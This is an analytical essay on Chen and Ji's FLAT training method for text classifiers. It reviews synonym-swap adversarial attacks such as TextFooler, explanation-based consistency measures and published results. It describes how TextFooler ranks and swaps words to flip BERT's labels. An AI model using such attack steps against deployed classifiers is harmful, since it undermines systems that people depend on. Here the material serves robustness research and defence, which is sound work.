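# Hanjie Chen on Adversarial Robustness and Model Explanation

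## Why judge robustness by explanations as well as predictions?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by altering inputs and counting how many answers are still correct. For a text classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews, the answers are the labels it assigns. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argued that this count is not enough. On their view, a robust classifier must give the altered text the same label as the original, and for the same reasons. They proposed a training method, FLAT, to produce such classifiers.

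Hanjie Chen did this work as a doctoral student of Yangfeng Ji at the University of Virginia, and has been an assistant professor at Rice University since July 2024. In *Bridging Humans and Machines*, a February 2023 talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Chen proposed using explanations throughout a model's training, testing and debugging, and named robustness as an example of what they can help diagnose.

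### Attacks that swap words

An adversarial example here is a text in which an attacker has replaced a few words with near-synonyms so that the model misclassifies it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler, one of the two attacks that Chen and Ji trained and tested against. TextFooler needs only the model's labels and confidence scores, not access to its internals.

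To rank the words of a text by influence, TextFooler deletes each in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 words of similar meaning and discards any that are a different part of speech or that move the sentence too far from the original on an automatic similarity score. Then it tries the rest. If any candidate flips the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

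Jin and colleagues measured the damage by after-attack accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly once the attack has altered them. BERT, a leading language model at the time, correctly labelled 90.9% of a sample of IMDB film reviews before the attack and 13.6% afterwards, though the attack changed only 6.1% of the words. The search for harmful swaps matters a great deal. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, put synonyms from a fixed list into about 200 short reviews without searching for ones that would cause errors. None of the labels given by DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, changed. This small test suggests that a model can be quite stable under ordinary rewording and still lose most of its accuracy when someone searches for the wording most likely to mislead it.

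The common defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model to collect adversarial examples, then trains it further on both the original and adversarial texts, each with its correct label. Because this procedure considers only labels, a model that reaches the right label on the altered text in a completely different way than on the original scores just as well as one that reaches it in the same way. Chen and Ji wanted to fix this problem.

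### Explanations as word scores

Explanations provide a way to compare how a model reaches its predictions. In this literature, an explanation is a set of scores, one for each word of the input, that measure how much each word contributed to one prediction. Chen and Ji call this an "interpretation" and took their scores from two well-known methods.

Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A word enters a neural network as a list of numbers, and the method compares the real input with a blank baseline in which, for text, all those numbers can be zero. It moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line, measures at each point how sensitive the output is to each number, and adds up the results:

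$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The scores sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), so they account for the whole change in output. The method measures sensitivity along the line from x′ to x because sensitivity at x alone can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the slope alone would give the input no credit, even though increasing the input from 0 raised the output.

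LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, scores words without using the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the model on each shortened version, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with the versions closest to the original counting most. A word's score is its weight in this sum.

### The argument from models A, B and C

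Chen and Ji make their case with two film reviews and three models, using Integrated Gradients to score the words. When an attacker swaps words in the first review, which is positive, model A changes its label and its word scores change completely. Ordinary testing would catch this failure, but model B would pass because it labels both versions positive. However, model B bases its label on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the altered version, and "cinema" doesn't indicate whether the film was any good.

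A further substitution, in a negative review, involves the words "dull" and "pesky". Model B does not treat them as equally important, relies on "cinema" again, and gives the wrong label. Model C labels both reviews and their altered versions correctly, and relies on corresponding words each time. On this reading, model B got the altered positive review right by luck. It had never learned that the substitute for "clever" was a sign of praise, and the neutral word it relied on instead happened to lead to the right label.

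The reasoning behind the example can be put in a few steps:

- The two texts of an original/adversarial pair differ only in words that mean the same.
- A model that handles those words as equivalents will give the word and its substitute similar weight.
- If the weights differ, a correct label on the altered text depends on something else in that text, which may be absent or misleading in the next text where the substitute turns up.
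- Word scores can reveal this dependence when the labels look fine.

Chen and Ji conclude that a robust model makes "the same predictions (what) based on the same reasons (how)".

Two reviews can illustrate a danger but can't show how common it is. Chen and Ji report a similar case from their experiments. After ordinary adversarial training, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) labelled "jacquot 's tosca is a treat" positive, with "treat" ranked as the most important word for that prediction. When "cure" replaced "treat", the label stayed positive, but the top-ranked word became "is", which gives no reason to think the reviewer liked the film.

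In this example, however, "cure" is a near-synonym of the medical verb "treat", not of the noun that means a pleasure. The altered sentence therefore loses much of its praise, and a model that gave "cure" as much weight as "treat" would arguably be making a mistake.

### Do the two texts mean the same?

Such swaps are common. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland, Ji and colleagues asked readers whether the changes had preserved a passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 for "agree". When the researchers tightened the attack's similarity and grammar checks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

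PWWS, the other attack that Chen and Ji trained against, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS produced against a BERT news classifier. Of the 26,600 substitutions, 20.2% used a synonym that matched the word's sense in the sentence. Another 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense of the word, an error like changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it".

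This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. It is reasonable to require similar weight for words that really are equivalent, such as "fantastic" and "marvelous". But if a bad swap changes the meaning of the text, a changed explanation may be correct. Testing labels alone has a similar problem, since it assumes that the old label still fits. Requiring the same reasons is more vulnerable, because a poor synonym often leaves the label correct but changes how strongly the word supports it.

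### Stable reasons can be bad, and changed reasons can be harmless

Even with perfect synonyms, a model can have consistent explanations and still rely on irrelevant words, as it would if it relied on "cinema" in every review. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real classifier with this sort of fault. It was trained to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

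Swapping other words in such a message could leave these reasons unchanged. Requiring "Posting" and its substitute to carry equal weight would not help either, because the model would then rely on another irrelevant word. High accuracy did not expose the problem, and consistency probably would not have either. Someone had to look at the words and see that they were irrelevant. Consistent reasons can therefore be at most one requirement among several. Chen and Ji also want correct predictions, but these do not expose irrelevant reasons when the test data share the quirks of the training data.

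A change of reasons can also be harmless. For example, a review might call a film clever, moving and superbly acted. If an attacker replaces "clever" with "ingenious" and "moving" then gets the highest score, the label still rests on good evidence. Having another sound cue to fall back on seems more like a strength than a weakness. Model B's change was a problem because the highest score moved to "cinema", which is not good evidence for the label.

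It might therefore be better to require relevant reasons in both texts. But somebody would have to judge relevance word by word for thousands of reviews. A computer can check consistency without human help, which I suspect is much of its appeal.

All of this also assumes that the word scores are reliable. Chen and Ji say they do not address whether the explanation method can be trusted.

### Two measures of consistency

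Chen and Ji compare the word scores for the two texts of a pair in two ways. Kendall's tau looks at the whole ranking. It takes every possible pair of words and asks whether the higher-scoring word of the two is still the higher one in the other explanation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that keep their order} - \text{pairs that reverse}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that equal numbers of pairs keep and reverse their order. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring words that the two explanations have in common. Chen and Ji set k to 5 for their main results and count synonyms as the same word, so swapping a word for its synonym does not by itself lower the score.

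Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, give a small example. A model labels a four-word text positive, and the explanation ranks the words Love, Classical, I, Music. After a slight disturbance to the input, the label is still positive, but the ranking is now Classical, Music, Love, I. Of the six pairs of words, three keep their order (Love above I, Classical above I, and Classical above Music) and three reverse (Classical and Music are now above Love, and Music is above I), so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. With k = 2, the top words were Love and Classical and are now Classical and Music. Only Classical is in both lists, so the intersection is one half.

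Neither number means much unless you know how long the texts are. If the top five words in two explanations were chosen at random, the explanations would share half of those words on average for a ten-word question, but only about 2% for a 250-word review. TREC, a set of short questions that Chen and Ji used, averages ten words a text, so a high top-5 score there is much less impressive than the same score on IMDB. Tau is less informative for long texts, because most words in a long review are unimportant, and tau counts a reversal between two of them as heavily as a reversal between the top two.

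A low similarity score may also reflect how the measure treats synonyms as much as how the model behaves. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives the example of a patient's sentence in which "real sickly" has replaced "really sick" and "alarmed" has replaced "worried". The explanations for the two versions rank seven words in broadly similar ways. Burger's version of Kendall's measure, which checks whether the same word stands at each place in the list, puts their similarity at 0, or at 0.23 with credit for related meanings. The formula above gives a tau of 0.52 when each substitute is treated as the word it replaced, since 16 of the 21 pairs keep their order.

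The two measures also cannot distinguish a harmless change of reasons from a bad one. In the four-word example, Music replaced Love among the top two words. If another word of affection had replaced Love, the intersection would still have been one half.

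## How does FLAT train a model to keep its reasons?

FLAT (feature-level adversarial training) adds one requirement to ordinary adversarial training. When an attack swaps one word for another, the model should treat the two as equally important. For this, Chen and Ji needed a number for each word's importance that training could adjust, and they took it from a method they had published two years earlier.

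### Learning which words matter

*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) introduced variational word masks (VMASK), a method that adds a layer to multiply each word's embedding (its list of numbers) by a random mask of 1 or 0. A 1 keeps the word and a 0 removes it. A word's global importance is the probability that its mask is 1. A small network computes this probability from the embedding alone, so "clever" has the same importance in every review. The network and the classifier are trained together.

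If x is the text and R its masks, the classifier receives Z = R ⊙ x, meaning each embedding times its mask. Chen and Ji wanted Z to contain as much information as possible about the correct label Y, and as little as possible about the text X. The information bottleneck, a general framework for such trade-offs, puts this as

$$\max_{Z}\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β is the weight on the second term.

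Neither term is easy to compute, so Chen and Ji use stand-ins derived from bounds. For the first, they take the average log-probability that the classifier gives the correct label after masking. For the second, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the masks and a fixed starting assumption called the prior. Their prior is Bernoulli(0.5), a fair coin flip for every word, which favours no word in advance. For a word with importance φ, the divergence from a fair coin is

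$$\phi\log\frac{\phi}{0.5} + (1-\phi)\log\frac{1-\phi}{0.5} = \log 2 - H(\phi)$$

where H(φ) = −φ log φ − (1 − φ) log(1 − φ) is the mask's entropy, or unpredictability. Since log 2 is a constant, subtracting the divergence has the same effect as adding the entropy. Training therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid R, x)] + \beta\, H(R \mid x)$$

The entropy bonus is largest when φ is 0.5, so a word's importance moves away from 0.5 only if that helps the model predict the label. If keeping a word raises the log-probability of the correct label by g on average, and nothing else in the model changes, the word's best importance is 1/(1 + e^(−g/β)). With β at 0.1, a helpful word with g = 0.2 ends up at 0.88, an irrelevant one at 0.5, and a misleading one with g = −0.2 at 0.12. The trained models fit this pattern. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, sentiment words such as "funnest" and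 "craveable" scored above 0.8, while the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5.

The final formula no longer measures how much of the text reaches the classifier. The divergence would be zero if every word had an even chance of being masked, even though about half the words would still get through, and it would be at its maximum if every word were masked. VMASK is easier to understand as a way of sorting words by usefulness than as a way of compressing the text.

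At test time, the model multiplies each word's embedding by the word's importance instead of making random draws, which roughly halves the embedding of an irrelevant word.

Chen and Ji tested VMASK on seven datasets with BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a convolutional network, here one that processes three to five words at a time). VMASK raised accuracy in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 2.6 percentage points. To test interpretability, they deleted the five words that an explanation method scored highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A bigger fall suggests that the method found words the model relies on. When LIME was used to explain BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, VMASK increased the average fall from 35.9 to 46.9 points. Across all the models, datasets and explanation methods, the fall was bigger with VMASK in 39 of 42 comparisons.

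These gains did not carry over to every model. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar deletion test on DistilBERT and on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained version of BERT. When LIME was used to choose which words to delete, VMASK did worse than the unmodified model in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also lowered accuracy in 7 of the 12.

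### The FLAT objective

VMASK learns from ordinary texts, and nothing in it makes a word and its substitute score alike. FLAT trains the masks on original and adversarial texts together and adds a penalty for differences:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{imp}$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the importance scores. The prediction loss is VMASK's objective with the sign reversed, applied to the original text x and the altered text x′:

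$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(R\odot x), y) - \beta H(R\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(R'\odot x'), y) - \beta H(R'\mid x')\big]$$

The loss ℓ is small when the classifier f gives the correct label y a high probability. The importance loss looks only at the positions where the attack replaced a word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{imp} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\big|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\big|\Big]$$

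If an attack replaces three words, the importance loss is the sum of three gaps, each the difference in importance between an original word and its substitute. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this loss in the training objective. With every mask fixed at 1 and no importance loss, FLAT is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

Chen and Ji start with a model trained only on the original data, then train it adversarially with the FLAT objective in place of the usual one. The updated model has different weaknesses, so they attack it again and train on the new examples. They repeat this cycle three to five times, until the results settle. They attack every training text in SST-2 and the TREC questions, but only a random 10,000 for the larger IMDB and AG News sets, to save computing time.

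### "Fantastic" and "marvelous"

Chen and Ji illustrate the aim with a review in which "marvelous" replaces "fantastic". A model with word masks but no adversarial training relies on "fantastic" in the original. In the altered version, it masks out "marvelous", relies on the neutral word "movie" instead, and gives the wrong label. The importance scores below are invented to show what FLAT is supposed to change.

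| Word | Importance before FLAT | Importance after FLAT |
|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| marvelous | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| movie | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before training, the classifier receives "marvelous" at a fifth of its strength and "movie" at half. The difference in importance between "fantastic" and "marvelous" adds 0.75 to the importance loss. After training, the classifier receives both "fantastic" and "marvelous" at nearly full strength, and the difference is 0.05.

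The importance loss alone could not produce this result, because it would be just as low if both words scored 0.2. The prediction loss prevents that, since the model needs a word of praise to label either text correctly. The entropy bonus also matters, because when Chen and Ji set β to 0, all the masks stayed close to 1. Every word was then about equally important, so the importance loss had almost no differences to reduce.

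In their example settings for an LSTM on SST-2, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.001. As the formulas are written, closing a gap of 0.75 would lower the total loss by 0.00075, while raising the probability of the correct label on one text from 50% to 85% would lower it by about 0.53. So I expect much of the rise in the importance of a word like "marvelous" to come from training on the altered text with its correct label, which rewards the model for keeping the word. But Chen and Ji found that removing the importance loss made this model easier to attack. The published code, UVa-NLP's *FLAT*, comes with instructions to search for β and γ between 0.0001 and 1,000, because the best values differ between models and datasets.

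### Why not give synonyms one shared score?

A simpler design would put synonyms into groups and give each group a single mask, so that a word and its substitute could never differ in importance. Chen and Ji tried this in a pilot with a CNN on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. They grouped words by their closeness in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together, and tested between 10 and 50 groups. Accuracy stayed at about 91% on unaltered articles but was between 1.2% and 1.9% after a TextFooler attack, compared with 8.7% for a CNN with no masks.

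Chen and Ji concluded that the model should instead learn word importance, using adversarial examples to identify which pairs of words need correcting. They also objected that grouping depends on a particular embedding space and requires fixing the number of groups in advance.

The pilot is weak evidence against sharing among synonyms because its groups were far too large. The AG News vocabulary has 21,821 words, so even with 50 groups, each averages 436 words, and with 10 groups, each averages over 2,000. Most words in a group that size are not synonyms. Unlike FLAT, the pilot as Chen and Ji describe it also did not train on adversarial examples, so it can't show how much of FLAT's advantage comes from learning importance.

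Sharing can work much better when the groups are small and the words in each group share their whole input rather than only a mask. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced each word with a code for its cluster of close synonyms before the text reached the model. They considered at most ten synonyms for each word. If "fantastic" and "marvelous" have the same code, the model receives the same input for both. On AG News, a CNN trained this way kept an accuracy of 80% or slightly more under three synonym attacks, compared with 36% to 46% after normal training. Its accuracy on unaltered articles fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. The attacks did not include TextFooler, and each test used 200 articles that the model had initially labelled correctly, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Chen and Ji's.

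In one experiment synonyms share a mask, and in the other they share a code. A shared mask only makes two words equally strong, so the classifier can still treat one as a sign of sports news and the other as a sign of business news. A shared code makes the words identical to the classifier, but this also erases real differences in meaning, and it protects only against substitutions within a cluster. FLAT keeps the words distinct and can learn from any pair that an attack finds.

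### Equal importance does not guarantee equal explanations

FLAT acts on word importance, not on explanations of individual predictions. Chen and Ji use Integrated Gradients and LIME only after training, to check whether the model's reasons have become more consistent. They contrast FLAT with earlier work on images that penalised differences between explanations. That approach ties training to whichever explanation method the developer picks.

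This makes their later tests more informative, since the model has not been trained directly to score well on them. But it also means FLAT can't guarantee consistent explanations. Suppose the rest of the classifier simply added up a contribution from each word, and that at full strength "fantastic" contributed 2 towards a positive label and "marvelous" 0.5. If both had an importance of 0.9, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would give them scores of 1.8 and 0.45. The explanations would differ even though FLAT had made the two words equally important. Training on both texts with the correct label may narrow this gap, but no term in the objective requires it.

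### Importance without context

A word's importance in FLAT also doesn't depend on the sentence around it. If training corrects the score of "marvelous" by raising it, the word has the higher score in every review, including reviews that no attack has altered. But a fixed score doesn't suit the many words that matter in some sentences and not in others. Sekhon and colleagues, who include Chen and Ji, give the example of "different", which conveys little about a film on its own but is praise in "refreshingly different". They criticise VMASK for choosing words without accounting for how they affect one another.

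Their alternative learns which pairs of words interact and mixes the embeddings of those words before they reach the classifier. In the deletion test with LIME, it beat both VMASK and the unmodified model in 20 of 24 comparisons. FLAT has no such interaction step. The layers after its mask can still combine "refreshingly" with "different", but they receive each word at the strength the mask has given it.

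Poor synonyms also do more harm because FLAT ignores context. After a swap like "cure" for "treat", FLAT pushes the two words' scores together in every text. A penalty that depended on context could at least limit the mistake to similar sentences.

### Word masks in SAFR

Chen's group at Rice later used VMASK for a different purpose. *SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) aims to reduce the overlap between the internal representations of different tokens (words or pieces of words) in a small transformer, the type of network that BERT is built from. The group did this because they believed such overlap makes a network harder to interpret. VMASK picks out the important tokens, and a penalty discourages their representations from overlapping with the others. Because VMASK cannot detect relations between tokens, a second penalty encourages overlap between tokens that the network's attention mechanism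 links strongly.

Chang and colleagues then ranked the tokens in each text by how little their representations overlapped with the rest, and deleted the top 30%. SAFR's accuracy fell by 17.2 points on SST-2 and 28.5 on IMDB, compared with 4.0 and 3.5 for an ordinary transformer. With the mask layer but neither penalty, accuracy fell by 8.1 and 4.9 points, so most of the effect came from the penalties. Deleting 30% of tokens at random lowered the SAFR models' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Before any deletion, SAFR was 2.8 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer on SST-2 and 1.7 points less accurate on IMDB.

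The ranking therefore identifies tokens that the model depends on. But the network had only one layer, and the deletion score was the researchers' own measure. Mixed representations may also be less of a problem than the researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that many of a language model's individual neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating mixed features.

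Chang and colleagues treat a large fall in accuracy as a sign of interpretability, but the same fall could also mean that a model is less robust. They did not test their models against attacks. After the deletions, the IMDB model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two labels. A model that relies on a few words is easier to explain, but an attacker also needs to change fewer words to alter its prediction. FLAT's masks encourage this reliance too, and its importance loss protects the model only if the model has learned to treat the substitutes an attacker will choose as important.

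## Does training for consistent reasons make models more robust?

Chen and Ji tested FLAT on an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa, a refined version of BERT. They trained each model on four tasks: judging film reviews from SST-2 and from IMDB, sorting AG News articles by topic, and sorting TREC questions by type. They used two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, for a total of 32 settings. In each setting, they compared a baseline trained only on the original texts, a model with ordinary adversarial training, and a model trained with FLAT. Ordinary adversarial training and FLAT used the same number of rounds of attack and retraining.

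They then attacked the test texts and measured after-attack accuracy and explanation consistency. To compare explanations, they scored the words for every possible label, not just the predicted one, and averaged the similarity over the labels. A flipped label therefore doesn't automatically count as a changed explanation.

In all 32 settings, FLAT had higher after-attack accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, as well as a higher Kendall's tau and a larger top-5 intersection when Integrated Gradients supplied the word scores. But the size of the advantage varied widely, as these six settings show. Each cell gives the baseline, then ordinary adversarial training, then FLAT.

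| Model, task and attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, SST-2, TextFooler | 1.98 / 2.53 / 37.07 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.70 |
| CNN, AG News, PWWS | 18.86 / 33.21 / 71.37 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.91 |
| DeBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 2.82 / 8.38 / 24.62 | 0.71 / 0.81 / 0.83 |
| LSTM, TREC, TextFooler | 44.40 / 51.20 / 55.20 | 0.62 / 0.51 / 0.68 |
| BERT, AG News, TextFooler | 11.84 / 30.67 / 32.29 | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.45 |
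| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 11.70 / 14.44 / 14.61 | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.44 |

FLAT's median advantage in accuracy was 5.2 percentage points. For BERT on SST-2 under PWWS, it was 0.17 points, or three reviews out of 1,821.

These gains came with little loss of accuracy on unaltered texts, where FLAT was never more than 2 points below the baseline. But most attacks on film reviews still succeeded. DeBERTa trained with FLAT labelled 94.3% of SST-2 reviews correctly before a TextFooler attack and 11.6% afterwards.

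### Higher accuracy with less consistent explanations

Models with ordinary adversarial training provide the best evidence that labels alone don't show whether a model's reasons are consistent. Their after-attack accuracy was higher than the baseline's in all 32 settings, but their tau was lower in 12 and no different in another 6. The biggest drop in tau was for BERT on AG News under TextFooler, from 0.39 to 0.25, while accuracy rose from 11.8% to 30.7%.

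These drops are surprising. An attack that flips a label usually changes the explanation too, so a model whose labels flip less often should have more consistent explanations for that reason alone.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports a similar result for models that select part of a text as evidence and base their predictions on it. Adversarial training aimed at the predictions did not make the selected evidence significantly more stable on film reviews or MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

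Only six of the 12 drops also appear with LIME, all of them for BERT or DeBERTa on film reviews. In the other six cases, tau with LIME stayed the same or rose. One of these is the LSTM on TREC under TextFooler, which Chen and Ji single out in their text. Ordinary adversarial training lowered its tau from 0.62 to 0.51 with Integrated Gradients but raised it from 0.20 to 0.36 with LIME. The finding is therefore fairly solid for the two larger models on film reviews and doubtful elsewhere.

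FLAT still had a higher tau than ordinary adversarial training in all 32 settings with LIME, but the difference was 0.02 or less in 12 of them. For BERT trained with FLAT, tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.25, not far above the 0 expected for unrelated rankings.

### Does more consistency go with more accuracy?

FLAT improved both accuracy and consistency, but this doesn't show that greater consistency made the models more accurate. If it did, FLAT's advantage in accuracy should tend to be largest where its advantage in tau is largest. The correlation between the two advantages is about 0.46 across the 32 settings, but about −0.15 without the two CNN results at the top of the table.

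For BERT on AG News, larger gains in consistency did not come with larger gains in accuracy. Under TextFooler, FLAT's tau was 0.20 higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Under PWWS, its tau was 0.01 higher and its accuracy 15.8 points higher. The results give little sign of a link between consistency and robustness, though one could be hidden by differences in how much room the tasks leave for improvement.

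A more direct test is to remove parts of FLAT and see what happens. Chen and Ji did this for the LSTM on SST-2 under TextFooler:

| Version | Accuracy on unaltered texts (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full FLAT | 84.79 | 17.76 |
| No importance loss | 83.96 | 9.99 |
| No entropy bonus | 84.34 | 8.18 |
| Neither | 84.40 | 8.35 |

Removing the importance loss reduced robustness by 7.8 points. It also made the gaps in importance between words and their synonyms vary more, which suggests the loss works as Chen and Ji intended. But they did not report tau for the reduced versions, so the test links robustness to equal importance for words and their synonyms, not to consistent explanations. The test also covers only one of the 32 settings.

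### Attacks the models had not seen

FLAT's corrections to a word apply in every text, so they should also help against attacks that search differently. Chen and Ji tested the SST-2 models trained on TextFooler examples against six other attacks, including PWWS and CLARE, which hides a word and uses a language model to fill the gap.

FLAT did best in all 24 combinations of model and attack. Ordinary adversarial training did worse than the baseline in 6 of the 24, so learning the right labels for one attack's examples sometimes made a model easier for another attack to fool. FLAT's results were again uneven. With FLAT, the CNN kept 42.6% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 8.7% after ordinary adversarial training, but DeBERTa kept only 1.4% under CLARE, compared with 1.1%.

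This test matters because real attackers choose their own words. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) criticise many defences for assuming that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will consider. FLAT only partly avoids this assumption, because it still depends on the pairs its training attack finds.

### One run per setting

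Chen and Ji ran each setting once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance. Some of the results suggest that it could be a lot. The CNN trained on TextFooler examples kept 42.6% under PWWS, while the CNN trained with FLAT on PWWS examples kept only 14.8%, even though training on the attack used in the test should have helped more.

The version of FLAT with neither extra term raises a similar doubt, because it should behave much like ordinary adversarial training but scored 8.35%, compared with 12.36% for ordinary adversarial training. FLAT's advantage was smaller than this 4-point difference in 15 of the 32 settings.

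Tuning may also have affected the results. Chen and Ji chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the unaltered test texts, which is weak evidence of how well it will resist an attack. FLAT had two more coefficients to tune than ordinary adversarial training.

Even so, 32 wins out of 32 would be extremely unlikely if FLAT made no difference. I think it probably helps, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the gain in any single setting.

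No independent test of FLAT seems to have appeared. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) later compared seven defences on SST-2, not including FLAT. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy was 8.6% for an undefended model and 55.0% with the best of the seven defences. The test conditions may differ from Chen and Ji's, so these results don't rank FLAT, but they show that much higher scores were possible.

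### What if the substitutes are not synonyms?

All of these results depend on attacks that often change a text's meaning. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic" to "sappy". Using a grammar checker, Morris and colleagues found that half of TextFooler's altered texts had more errors than the originals. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attack methods it tested fooled the classifiers, but the altered texts were often unnatural and often no longer fitted their original labels.

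A model that still labels the review of the "baffling" and "sappy" film positive counts as robust, although that label is arguably wrong. Some of FLAT's gain may therefore come from not responding to real changes of meaning. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell only slightly, which suggests that this did not harm ordinary classification much.

Other swaps are more reasonable. When TextFooler changed "a very bad sign" to "a very wicked sign", the CNN with ordinary adversarial training switched its label to positive, while the CNN trained with FLAT kept the negative label. Chen and Ji wanted this sort of correction, although "wicked" can also be slang for "excellent".

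Morris and colleagues also tested whether better substitutes make adversarial training more effective. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 short film reviews, while their stricter version of the attack produced 825. They trained BERT with each set separately and averaged the results over five runs. Neither set made a significant difference to robustness.

Chen and Ji's closest setting agrees with this, although the gains they reported from ordinary adversarial training seem to conflict with it. For BERT on SST-2, also a set of short film-review texts, several rounds of training against TextFooler raised after-attack accuracy only from 4.7% to 5.6%, while FLAT reached 12.4%. Chen and Ji used the attacks' default settings, so their results don't show how much of FLAT's advantage would remain against the stricter attack, where the swaps preserve meaning.

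### A guarantee for images

For image classifiers, there is a proof that consistent explanations can protect the label. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used heat maps as explanations. The map I(x, y) shows how much each part of image x supports label y, and its values add up to the classifier's score for that label, f_y(x). Suppose that an attack turns x, which the classifier labels y, into x′, which it labels y′. Boopathy and colleagues measure the change in explanation using the maps for both labels, and prove that it cannot be small:

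$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the sizes of the changes across the map. The proof is short:

- A map must change by at least as much as its total does. The map for y therefore changes by at least f_y(x) − f_y(x′), and the map for y′ by at least f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x).
- Added together, these come to f_y(x) − f_y′(x) plus f_y′(x′) − f_y(x′).
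- The attack succeeded, so f_y′(x′) is at least as large as f_y(x′). The last difference is therefore zero or more, and leaving it out gives the bound.

The right-hand side is half of the correct label's original lead over the wrong one. If the explanation always changes by less than this, no attack can flip the label.

Kendall's tau gives no such guarantee because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when its word scores add up to more than zero. "Clever" scores 3 and "dull" scores −2, so the total is 1. If a substitute for "clever" scores only 1, the total becomes −1 and the label flips. The order hasn't changed, so tau is still 1.

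Boopathy and colleagues then trained classifiers to keep their heat maps stable, without training them on the correct labels of attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, these classifiers were 27.0% accurate under attack, compared with 17.0% for classifiers given ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they were less accurate than the adversarially trained classifiers, at 79.0% compared with 89.0%. Each figure comes from 200 test images and an attack as strong as the one used in training.

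The results depended heavily on how the training measured changes in explanation. When it penalised changes only in the correct label's map, after-attack accuracy on the digits was 12.5%. Yet these maps were fairly stable, and their rankings kept an average tau of 0.69 even under attacks designed to change them. An earlier method that penalised changes in Integrated Gradients scores kept 0.5% of the digits correct. Consistent explanations can therefore make a classifier robust, but only under the right measure, and the measures that Chen and Ji report have no comparable proof.

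### Training on reasons marked by people

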